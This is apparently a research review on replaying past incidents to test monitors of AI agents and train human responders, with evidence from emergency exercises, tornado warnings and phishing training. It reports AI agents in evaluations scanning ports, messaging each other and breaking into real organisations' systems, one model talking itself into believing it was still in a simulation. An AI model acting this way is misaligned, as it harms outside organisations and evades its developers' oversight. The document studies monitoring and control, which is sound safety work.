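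Software companies have tried the same design. *Incident Groundhog Day* (Silatani, 2024) describes an experiment in which 20 incident managers separately handled the same simulated outage at a fictitious online shop. The conference abstract mentions that the responders differed and that some behaviour the organisers expected did not occur, but it gives no details of either. The experiment is a good model for AI developers, though the abstract offers little evidence about what makes a good responder. Silatani also has a commercial interest in the method.

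Uptime Labs' drills are "staged worlds", simulations that reproduce the mental difficulties of a real incident without copying any particular company's systems. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Uptime Labs* (2025), written by a consultant who advises the company, says the drills have no single correct solution. A designer might include evidence for a wrong first theory, to see whether people abandon it when new information arrives, or a choice in which every option has a serious drawback. A checklist of correct steps would be a poor way to score such a drill, because two people could take different routes and both do well.

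### Judging decisions without hindsight

Once people know how an event turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been.

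In Fischhoff's experiments, people who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely, even when it was false, and changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In further experiments, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to estimate what others who did not know it would have said. They still overestimated how well they or other people could have foreseen it, so asking a scorer to ignore the outcome is not enough.

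The 27 June decision is hard to score fairly because scorers know what happened at Hugging Face two weeks later. That knowledge can make it seem obvious that OpenAI's staff should have stopped a run in which agents were scanning ports and leaving each other messages.

Blind scoring deals with much of this. The scorer sees the evidence the trainee had when it decided, its choice and its stated reasons, but nothing from later in the record. The scorer should also judge null cases in the same batch, without knowing which they are. If every case ended badly, scorers will soon notice and judge accordingly.

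Trainees also need protection from hindsight, because they may reconstruct their reasoning to fit the result. In the 2012 radar experiment, Heinselman and colleagues did not tell forecasters what the storm had done until after the debriefing. Each forecaster first went through a video of their screen with a researcher, who typed up a timeline of what the forecaster had noticed and thought. They then watched the video again to correct the timeline and add detail.

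Trainers should also set the criteria before the first trainee starts. For the port sweep, they might ask whether the trainee found out what the agents were using the message board for, checked which machines the scan had reached, and said what further evidence would justify stopping the run. A scorer can answer these questions without knowing about the breach, and a trainee who lets the run continue can still do well on all of them.

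Hindsight can also influence the scoring criteria. Someone writing them today might ask whether the trainee checked with other teams if they had seen the board before. That is a good question, but it comes to mind easily because OpenAI has since disclosed the May sighting. Someone who has read the evidence only up to the decision should write the criteria, but such a person may be hard to find for an incident this famous.

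Giving the case to many experienced engineers who don't know the outcome sets a fairer standard. If 18 out of 20 let the run continue on the same evidence, the original decision was ordinary, and the developer should look at the information its staff receive or the rules they follow. If 18 out of 20 stop it, the original responders probably missed something their colleagues would have seen. The engineers must not recognise the case, so the developer would do better to use one of its many unpublished incidents, with the names changed.

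## What can replays show about automated monitors and AI responders?

A monitor that only raises alerts can't change what the recorded agent did, so a developer can test it with a fixed replay. The developer gives the monitor each archived item at the point in the replay when it first became available. The developer records when the monitor first alerts on each incident and how often it alerts on ordinary work, then runs the next version on the same cases.

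In the password-file example, the log entry arrived at 10:15 and the monitor flagged it at 10:31. If a new version flags it at 10:17, the on-call staff gain 14 minutes. But if that version also alerts on 40 of 10,000 ordinary trajectories, up from ten with the old one, the staff will be paged needlessly more often.

The test is best at catching mistakes. If an engineer rewrites a monitor's instructions to cut false alarms and the monitor stops detecting port sweeps, replaying the alert of 27 June would expose the problem before the new version goes live. Software engineers call this a regression test. Passing it shows little more than that the new version still catches incidents the developer already knows about.

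Many tests of monitors don't measure when an alert would have been raised. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score each session once, after it has finished. That is reasonable for an audit, the use they intend, but it can't show whether a monitor would have alerted in time, because the decisive evidence might be in the session's last line.

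A replay also doesn't test whether anyone had switched the monitor on. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning before July 2026, but it did not run them on the evaluations in which agents broke out. OpenAI found that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is encouraging about the monitor. But it doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised over those weeks, and a full test would need that number too.

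### When serious incidents are rare

Suppose a developer has a million trajectories, and 100 of them contain a serious incident. Its monitor catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other trajectories.

- Real alerts: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,900 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

The same monitor, tested on 1,000 incidents and 1,000 ordinary trajectories, raises 900 real alerts and one false one. More than 99% of its alerts are now real, although only the mix of cases has changed.

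Engineers call the share of alerts that are real "precision", which is one minus the false alarm ratio. If π is the share of trajectories that contain an incident, *d* the probability of detection and *f* the share of ordinary trajectories that the monitor wrongly flags, then

precision = π*d* ÷ (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

For half the alerts in the example to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 ordinary trajectories. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need about 33,000 ordinary trajectories with no false alarms, because a monitor with none on *n* trajectories could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

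The best public figure for how often incidents occur is lower than one in 10,000. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about 43 per million, in hacking tests, where one would expect more trouble than in office work. On those runs, the monitor in the example would catch about five of the six and raise about 141 false alarms.

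Attacks and failures are much more common in published tests than in real use. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) is an extreme example. The precision it reports is 97% to 99%, largely because 144 of the 165 test runs are failures. It acknowledges this and warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

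Abbasi and colleagues also ran their own detectors for agents hijacked by instructions that an attacker planted in something the agent reads. One had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless session, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, a detector can score well and still raise mostly false alerts. With attacks in 2% of sessions, 200 times as common as in the example above, this detector raised 12 false alerts for every real one.

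Its precision was 7.6% with the standard mix of harmless sessions and ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of those sessions were easy to mistake for attacks. A tester should therefore report how many null cases the set contained.

Some benchmarks now account for how rare incidents are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the formula above to report precision at a chosen incident rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the alert threshold using only ordinary trajectories, which developers have plenty of. A developer could decide how many false alarms its staff can handle, set the threshold to match, and replay known incidents to see how many the monitor still catches.

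Coarse scores limit this method. If a monitor rates trajectories from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.5% of ordinary ones, even flagging only the 10s will wrongly flag 0.5% of ordinary trajectories. Longer trajectories also produce more false flags. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless trajectories that contain 1,000 actions.

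A second stage can help a lot, which is presumably why OpenAI uses several. Suppose another monitor examines the 1,090 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. Staff then receive 81 real alerts and 20 false ones, so 80% are real, but the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 incidents. This assumes the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A replay of both stages would test that assumption.

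### AI responders

Some automated systems investigate incidents or repair the damage, as well as raising alerts. Researchers have tested such systems on break-ins, on agents' own mistakes and on failures in large computer systems. Each test covers part of the work of responding to an escape by a developer's own agents, though none involved such an escape.

After a break-in, a responder has to find everything the intruder left behind. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on this task. They built ten cloud servers, attacked each one over a network and saved a copy of its disk. Each model received the disk copy and a security product's alerts and scan results, and had to report what had happened and plan the repairs. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had triggered alerts. The rest had left unflagged traces on the disk.

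In other replays, a trainee may ask for evidence that nobody recorded. A frozen disk partly solves this problem because the model can open any file that was on the machine. However, the test has no running clock, so it measures how thorough a responder is, not how fast.

Three judge models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints designed by security experts. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% on detection and 65.7% on planning. Those averages cover only nine of the ten servers, because the model refused on safety grounds to work on the tenth, which contained a self-spreading worm. A company that plans to rely on an AI responder would want to find out about such a refusal before a real incident.

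No model found and fixed everything on any server. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection but 36.0% on planning. The models' plans often began with a good step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left stolen credentials in use or included no check that the repair had worked. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

Wang and colleagues then gave some models written procedures based on how human experts investigate. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score on another server fell by 12 points, probably because the model stopped looking when it reached the end of the procedure. An average over all ten servers could have hidden that decline, so developers should compare versions case by case.

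A different approach is to have the agent deal with its own mistakes as it works. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives an agent rules that each specify a tool, a condition to check after the agent uses that tool, and a remedy. For example, after running Python code, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, stops the task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

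The researchers gave agents risky tasks and counted the cases in which harm occurred. AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents caused by coding agents, all 143 in a simulated household and 44 of 47 in web browsers. The checks took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, and containment and recovery took another 11 to 26 seconds, which is faster than any human team could manage. Some harm, such as posting a sensitive file online, was irreversible, and in those cases AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

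AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean 35,000 false alarms in a million trajectories. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks, so it may never have reached some of the actions that could set off an alarm. In AIR, the agent that caused the incident also does the checking and the repairs, which seems fine for accidents but not for an agent that is hiding something.

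The closest thing to a replay programme built on real incidents is Diviner, which Meta uses to find the causes of failures in its recommendation and ranking infrastructure. A lead agent divides the investigation among worker agents, which query logs and other records, and human responders decide what to do with the findings. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the system's investigations against records that responders had reviewed afterwards. It identified the exact cause in 45% of cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It averaged 80% on whether its claims followed from valid evidence. They scored this separately because a correct answer can be a lucky guess.

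These scores exclude incidents without a reliable reviewed cause, so they are little help in judging performance on incidents that people couldn't solve either. They also vary by type of failure. Diviner found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure and network failures but only 25% of failures caused by experiments. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to missing evidence. The median investigation took about 15 minutes, and 95% finished within 24 minutes, which would fit within OpenAI's half-hour.

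They also used replay to check whether Diviner's design added anything to the underlying model. Claude worked on the same past incidents with and without Diviner, starting from the contents of the original alert. The researchers withheld the later discussion and the reviewed outcomes, and supplied saved responses from the diagnostic tools where they had them. Diviner raised the exact-cause score by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), to 30%. Meta also compared live incidents. In teams that had tailored Diviner to their systems, incidents that used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. The replay result is better evidence, because the live incidents may have differed in other ways.

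Diviner records whether a query correctly found nothing or failed, a distinction worth copying in any replay for AI responders. An archive needs a similar label for evidence that nobody saved. Otherwise, an AI responder that asks for a missing log will get an empty answer and may conclude that the agent did nothing.

### Knowing the answer in advance

A language model may already have read about the incident it is being tested on. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is public, so a model trained on web pages from after August 2026 may know how the incident ends. Familiarity seems to have helped in SecRespond, where the easiest server was one that the attackers had entered through a famous flaw in Log4j. Wang and colleagues note that the models already knew about that flaw.

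A model could still recognise a published incident from its sequence of events after the names are changed. Unpublished incidents are safer, provided the developer keeps them out of the model's training data. Reference material can also reveal the answers, so when Diviner looks up similar past incidents during a historical test, it uses a copy of its library from before the incident being tested.

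Developers can also make a replay test too easy by tuning a monitor on the cases they later use to test it. OpenAI used what it learned from reviewing the July incident to improve its monitor's detection of the types of behaviour involved. This was right for safety, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the deployed monitor includes those improvements. If it does, the early page on the replayed incident is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident.

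AIR has a similar problem, because Xiao and colleagues wrote its rules from the risk categories in the same datasets they used for testing. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate was 85% for coding agents, 96% for household tasks and 89% for browser tasks. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 had also seen example tasks from the datasets.

A detector's high score on one collection of cases may not carry over to another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic trajectories, and tested them on recorded agent runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. None did better than chance. One design reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within AgentDojo, where surface features such as repeated attack phrases made attacks easy to identify. A monitor that prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request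 scored 0.930 without training on either collection. Even so, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false if attacks made up 2% of sessions.

### Incidents that nobody caught

An archive of known incidents contains only those that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 incidents happened last year and the old monitor caught 60. The other 40 are in the archive, but as ordinary work. The developer now compares two new versions:

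| | Caught, of the 60 known | Caught, of the 40 unnoticed | Detection rate in the replay | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 57 | 10 | 95% | 67% |
| Version B | 50 | 35 | 83% | 85% |

Version A wins the replay, although Version B is much better. The replay also counts B's 35 new discoveries as false alarms.

A replay can score a correct alert as a mistake if nobody has discovered the incident yet. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic found in July dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. If Anthropic had replayed those runs in June, it would probably have made this error. Somebody should therefore read a new version's extra alerts before counting them as false.

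Reading trajectories at random is a poor way to find what the old monitor missed. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic instead looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and identified all three incidents within two days. A targeted search is fast, but it finds only the kind of incident someone has thought to look for.

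Reviewers may also disagree about what they find. On *PreAct-Bench*, human annotators who rated trajectories from 0 to 5 had an average agreement score of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer should have more than one person label the doubtful cases.

### Newer models and later cases

An archive also goes out of date as developers replace their models. The three models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the differences show how a monitor could become outdated too. A monitor that looked for a model admitting it had reached a real system might have caught Opus 4.7 but missed Mythos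 5.

The tools also change. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors' ranking reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools that were in the training data. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a detector compares each run with a reference set of trusted runs. Its performance fell when the agent changed and recovered once the researchers rebuilt the reference set from the new agent's trusted runs. So a developer may be able to repair some monitors without waiting for the new model to cause an incident.

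Splitting the cases by date, so that the developer tunes the monitor only on incidents from before a chosen date and tests it on later ones, helps with several of these problems. It keeps the test cases out of the tuning and makes them more likely to involve newer models. It prevents leaks from training data only if the later incidents became public after the model's training data ends. It doesn't help with incidents that nobody caught, because those are missing from the later part of the archive too.

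A random split is worse because many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared techniques, so a random half of their trajectories would closely resemble the other half. Abbasi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which random splits raised AUROC by up to 25.8 points compared with splits that kept tasks separate.

Once engineers have studied later incidents that a monitor missed and changed the monitor to catch them, those incidents also become tuning cases and can no longer serve as new tests. Meta has run more than 100 cycles of proposing and testing updates to Diviner's written knowledge, and the skills it updated scored 20–40% higher afterwards. But Ghosh and colleagues say they haven't shown that the updates improve future investigations. Showing that would require testing on later incidents that weren't used to write or check the updates.

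### Control protocols

A developer can replay an archive through a whole control protocol, as well as through one monitor, to check whether an alert would have reached the right people, whether the rules would have required a pause, and how much harmless work they would have interrupted. For example, under OpenAI's August rule, responders would probably have had to pause the run behind the 27 June port sweep if the alert had counted as severe, because they had traced the alert to real agent activity and couldn't have called it a false positive.

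A replay can show how a new protocol handles the recorded behaviour, but the recorded agents were working under the old controls. A model that faces different limits, or expects someone to read its reasoning, may behave better or may look for another way round the controls. Finding out how it behaves under the new protocol requires running it again.

OpenAI showed recorded actions from the Hugging Face incident to the automatic reviewer it offers customers for its coding agent. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also built a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's public products cut that tendency by a factor of more than 100. Replaying the July trajectories could not have revealed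 this effect, because the agents that produced them worked without those instructions.

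## Does practice improve the response to real crises?

High replay scores are useful only if people also respond better to real incidents. Trainers use the word "transfer" for the extent to which practice improves performance in real events. AI developers don't appear to have published anything on transfer from incident replays, so the evidence has to come from people who have practised for emergencies much longer, such as hospital staff, police officers, firefighters and weather forecasters, and from companies that train employees to spot fraudulent emails.

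### Four levels of evidence

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American training specialist, sorted the possible effects of a course into four levels. Researchers often use his scheme to judge emergency exercises.

| Level | What it measures | Example for an AI responder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | What participants thought of the training | An engineer says the replay felt realistic |
| 2. Learning | What they know or can do afterwards | The engineer does better on a replay of a different incident |
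| 3. Behaviour | What they do differently at work | When a real page arrives, the engineer asks whether other teams have seen the agents doing this before |
| 4. Results | Whether outcomes improve | The company stops real incidents sooner, with no more needless halts |

Every replay score is level 2 evidence, however realistic the replay. Level 1 evidence is the easiest to collect, since it takes only a questionnaire, but it is also the weakest, because people can enjoy an exercise and learn nothing from it. Levels 3 and 4 usually require a real emergency. These are rare and differ a lot from each other, and researchers seldom get to decide who has practised before one.

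### What the reviews of exercises found

The largest of four recent reviews is *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), by a team led by Elena Skryabina. It covers 86 studies of exercises for health workers, about three-quarters of them American. Just after an exercise, participants usually knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident, and organisations had often found gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies looked at effects on everyday work or on a real emergency, so it is unclear from the review whether the gains last or carry over to either.

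Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, sorted 20 studies by Kirkpatrick's levels. Seven measured participants' reactions, 15 measured learning, and only one measured behaviour and results. That study examined the response to a school shooting in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, six months after a full-scale exercise. It measured how responders performed their tasks, how long they took and how many casualties died. These are the right kind of outcomes to measure, but a single shooting can't show what the same responders would have done without the exercise.

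Some of these studies measured learning only loosely. In eight of the 15, evaluators assessed the whole response system, for example whether staff had put the official protocols into effect. Only two exercises had assessments before and after, so good performance in the rest may mean that the exercise taught people something or that they were already good. Pek and colleagues describe the exercises as generally effective, but found the measures too varied to combine into one estimate. All 20 studies were observational, so none randomly assigned people to practise or not.

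A third review, *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024), draws on 31 studies published since 2000. It reports better critical thinking, communication and knowledge of roles, as well as more confidence and less stress. The review is mainly useful for identifying which features of an exercise help people learn, and it covers much less about what happens in a disaster afterwards.

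In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 36 studies to compare live exercises with much cheaper ones. In an Emergo exercise, whiteboards represent the scene of an accident and the departments of a hospital, and staff move symbols for patients, colleagues and equipment. There is no smoke or fake blood, but patients arrive, treatment takes time, and the hospital can run out of beds. The review covered six studies of Emergo-type exercises, seven of full-scale exercises, 13 of functional exercises and ten of live drills. The researchers concluded that Emergo-type exercises offer similar learning outcomes to live ones.

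This is mildly good news for replay, which also puts the effort into timing and decisions and very little into recreating the physical setting. But the finding comes from comparing the lists of benefits that different studies reported. The researchers did not grade the studies for quality, which is normal for this type of review. Of the 36 studies, 17 relied on observation or on discussions after the exercise, and only six tested participants before and after. Five reported outcomes without explaining how they were evaluated.

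The four reviews include 173 studies in total, but this probably counts many studies more than once because the reviews cover similar ground. They agree that participants' knowledge and confidence usually rise, at least for a while, but that hardly any studies have tracked how participants respond in a real emergency.

Better-designed studies have often measured opinions as well. Peterson and Perry (1999), in *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, studied two exercises for professional firefighters in a quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment. After successful exercises, the firefighters had a higher opinion of their teamwork, training and equipment. The effect on their opinion of the planning was unclear.

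Under OpenAI's August rule, an engineer who is more confident but no more accurate after training may accept an innocent explanation too quickly and let a dangerous run continue. An evaluation based only on engineers' reported confidence would count this training as a success.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

The 2017 Manchester Arena bombing is one of the few cases with so much evidence about both the practice and the real event. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the arena, in northern England. Local health staff had held two large exercises two months earlier, and police had taken part in one the year before. Researchers later surveyed the health staff, and a public inquiry examined the emergency response in detail.

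The first health exercise, Elsa, was a tabletop on 22 March in which 108 people, mostly commanders, discussed an attack with about 400 casualties. The second, Socrates, ran in real time a week later, using the Emergo whiteboards and symbols. Its scenario was a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both exercises tested a new plan, still in draft, that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

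For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from people who had responded in Manchester. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups had similar jobs and experience.

People who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared by their training than people who had not, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06. This was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons, but it probably isn't due to chance even with that many (p = 0.001). The two groups gave similar ratings to the effectiveness of their own response (4.06 and 3.94, p = 0.51) and to command, communication and equipment. Nearly everyone in both groups said their role had been clear.

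Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The study relies entirely on participants' own accounts, given between three and seven months after the attack, and people who have spent a day on an exercise may be inclined to think it was worthwhile. The researchers also worked for the public body whose emergency department helped with the exercises, although they did not deliver the exercises themselves.

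The lack of a difference in effectiveness isn't good evidence against exercises either. With groups this small, the results are compatible with the exercises lowering the average rating by 0.2 points or raising it by nearly 0.5. The comparison group had some practice too, since 46% of those who answered had rehearsed their organisation's major incident plan in the previous three years. The two groups also worked side by side, and one consultant recalled colleagues saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If people who have practised help those who haven't, both groups do better and the difference between them shrinks.

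The 21 interviews are more informative than the ratings because some people described particular decisions. One clinician had learned from Socrates to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to theatre on the night. Others described a one-way route for patients through the emergency department, and blood supply problems they had found in the exercise and fixed in the weeks before the bombing. These are claims about behaviour (level 3) and are specific enough to check against hospital records, though nobody seems to have done so.

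Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates, the real-time exercise, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop. The gap was smaller among the eight people who attended both, of whom five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa. The timing may have mattered as much as the format. One member of staff panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing their tasks and "fell into training mode", but did not know whether this would have worked six months after the exercise.

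Outside the survey, the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, also found that the draft hospital plan worked well. Ambulance crews sent casualties to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, and staff were waiting for them. One of Skryabina and colleagues' interviewees said the decision to use the unfinished plan that night depended on the confidence Socrates had given people in it. This is probably the best evidence from Manchester that practice improved a real outcome, and the benefit came from both testing the plan and training people. Saunders was still concerned about how long patients had waited to reach hospital.

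Most of what the inquiry found was much worse. Armed police soon established that there were no gunmen in the room where the bomb went off, and the officer commanding police there thought it safe enough for other rescuers, but nobody from the other services asked him. Only one paramedic reached the room in the first 44 minutes, and three in total went in. The fire service had suitable stretchers but was absent, so police, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Saunders concluded that one of the people who died would probably have survived if the response had been better.

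These services had plans and had practised them. Since about 2012, Britain's emergency services have worked under joint principles under which commanders should meet in one place and share what they know about the risks. On the night, the commanders did not meet. Saunders heard about earlier exercises in which similar things had gone wrong, and found that the services had not always fixed the problems they knew about.

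The clearest example is the police force duty officer, who had to run the first stage of the response from the control room. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that 26 minutes after the explosion, he was struggling to perform all his roles and people could hardly reach him by phone. He had declared Operation Plato, the response plan for a terrorist attack by roaming gunmen, but had not told the ambulance and fire services.

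Police knew about this problem before the bombing. In May 2016 the force took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack in Manchester, and the inquiry found that the duty officer was overwhelmed there too. That November, the police inspectorate told an assistant chief constable that the duty officer might not cope in such an attack, as Ng (2021) reports in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* lists among the inquiry's main findings that the force knew about the risk by 2017 and failed to take adequate steps. In its response to the inquiry, Greater Manchester Police accepted this and admitted that it "did not act upon learning from previous exercises".

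The survey and the inquiry do not really contradict each other, because Skryabina and colleagues mostly surveyed hospital staff, while the worst failures happened at the scene and in control rooms. Hospital staff found some faults in March and fixed them before May, but the police did not deal with theirs in the year they had.

More practice for the duty officer might not have helped much, because one person still had too many jobs. The same could happen with an on-call engineer. If trainee after trainee misses the deadline in a replay because three teams keep ringing for updates, the company should put a second person on the rota, since repeating the replay would mostly teach people to ignore the phone.

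The duty officer denied that he had been overwhelmed. He told the inquiry that he chose not to tell the other services about Operation Plato because he feared they would keep their staff out of the room. Saunders still found that the officer had too much to do. But if the officer's account is even partly right, a lighter workload would have solved only part of the problem. He would also have needed practice with ambulance and fire commanders, so that he knew how they would react to the news and they knew what he expected of them.

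Saunders's recommendations suggest that exercises had lacked some of the people who needed to take part. He recommends that the regional fire control room, which receives and passes on emergency information, and ambulance staff without specialist training join exercises with other services. At one point he suggested abandoning the joint principles because they had also failed in earlier incidents. The witnesses persuaded him that the principles were still the best approach and that the services needed more practice of the right sort.

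### The national record on tornado warnings

American weather forecasters have a longer record, with far more events. The National Weather Service has required them to complete simulations every year since 2002, and it compares its warnings with the tornadoes that followed. If replay training carries over well to real events, the improvement might appear in the national figures.

Bewley and colleagues found that the agency missed its goals for both detection and lead time in every financial year from 2011 to 2022, although it met its false alarm goal in nine of those 12 years. Detection and lead time both got worse after 2011. Forecasters were completing their required simulations throughout this period.

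Missing the goal doesn't show that the simulations failed. Managers chose that number, and forecasters might have done worse without training. The rule covers every forecast office, so there are no untrained offices to compare with.

Bewley and colleagues could not determine why performance had declined, but they cite research that suggests a reason. After a series of tornadoes in spring 2011, including one that struck Joplin, Missouri, forecasters seem to have tried to reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. They issued fewer warnings and missed more tornadoes. An invented example shows how this can lower a detection rate without any loss of skill. Suppose 30 storms in a year produce tornadoes, and forecasters rank every storm by how threatening it looks:

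| | Storms warned | Tornadoes caught | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The 80 most threatening | 24 of 30 | 80% | 70% |
| After | The 60 most threatening | 21 of 30 | 70% | 65% |

The forecasters rank the storms equally well in both rows. They meet the agency's goals for both measures in the first row but miss its 72% goal for detection in the second. Training could have improved their ranking slightly over the same period, and a higher threshold for warning would have hidden the improvement.

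The weather also affects the figures. The official lead time is averaged over a tornado's whole life, so if forecasters warned before the tornado formed, each extra minute it lasts adds 30 seconds to the lead time. A year of short tornadoes will therefore look worse than a year of long ones, even if forecasters give the same notice before each.

Crediting training for selected good results would be just as wrong. Since 2008, the agency has met its lead-time goal for the strongest tornadoes, those rated 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5. These make up about 3% of the total, roughly 44 a year, and cause most of the serious harm. Simulations may have helped, since trainers like to use major storms, but strong tornadoes also often come from storms that are easier to recognise. They tend to last longer too, which raises the official lead-time figure regardless of training.

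Level 4 evidence would have to show that warnings save more lives, which is even harder. The agency has no official measure of how its warnings affect deaths or economic losses. It told Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone. With about 1,400 tornadoes a year, that is at most about 20 deadly ones, and half of those kill a single person. Whether a tornado hits a town or a field could easily affect the number of deaths more than better training does.

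Comparing forecast offices with each other would be more useful than looking at the national average. The agency has 122 offices, and Bewley and colleagues found that they differ considerably on all three measures, even where tornadoes are about equally common. The researchers could not determine why, but suggest that experience, training and staffing may play a part. Comparing offices that train a lot with those that train a little could mislead, because a well-staffed office has more time for simulations and also more people on shift in a storm. The agency could learn a good deal about whether practice carries over to real storms, at little extra cost, by introducing a new kind of simulation in a randomly chosen half of its offices and in the rest two years later.

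The agency would have to be willing to find out, though. According to Bewley and colleagues, its parent organisation had moved ten tornado research projects into everyday use since 2020 without measuring whether any improved warnings. Officials told the researchers the organisation lacked the expertise to do such evaluations.

### The Caney tornado

On 28 April 2026, a tornado rated 2 on the same scale hit Caney, Oklahoma. Price (2026), in *Forecasters rely on phased array radar for tornado warning*, reports that forecasters in nearby Norman used an experimental phased-array radar, the fast kind from the replay experiments, when deciding whether to issue warnings. Kristofer Tuftedal, a scientist who works on the radar, said its data were a big part of the decision to issue a tornado warning earlier than forecasters would have with their usual data.

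The Caney warning is consistent with those experiments, in which forecasters tended to warn earlier when they had fast data. The replays let researchers test the radar's benefits on old storms years before anyone relied on it for a public warning. An AI developer could similarly replay incidents to staff with and without a new monitoring dashboard before buying or building it for everyone.

Still, this evidence comes from one storm, and Price does not report how many minutes the forecasters gained. Her article comes from the university that helps develop the radar. Forecasters turned to the experimental radar partly because the area's standard radar had technical problems earlier that day, so some of the benefit may have come from having a second radar of any kind.

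Researchers could settle this by repeating the replay experiment with the Caney recording and forecasters who don't know the storm. They should include other storms from that afternoon too. The head of the Norman office said the fast data also helped his staff decide several times not to issue a warning, and those decisions are easy to overlook when a tornado makes the news.

None of this is evidence that replay trains people, since a replay can be a good test of a tool even if no participants get better at the job. The forecasters at Caney may have practised on dozens of simulations or only the minimum, and the article gives no reason to think the amount of practice made a difference.

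### A randomised trial of phishing training

The study with the strongest design in this area tested a much simpler kind of training, which teaches people to spot phishing emails. These emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this method at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. Over eight months, they sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, whom they had randomly assigned to different kinds of lesson or to none.

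On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The researchers also found no significant link between having recently taken the mandatory annual security course and avoiding the fake emails.

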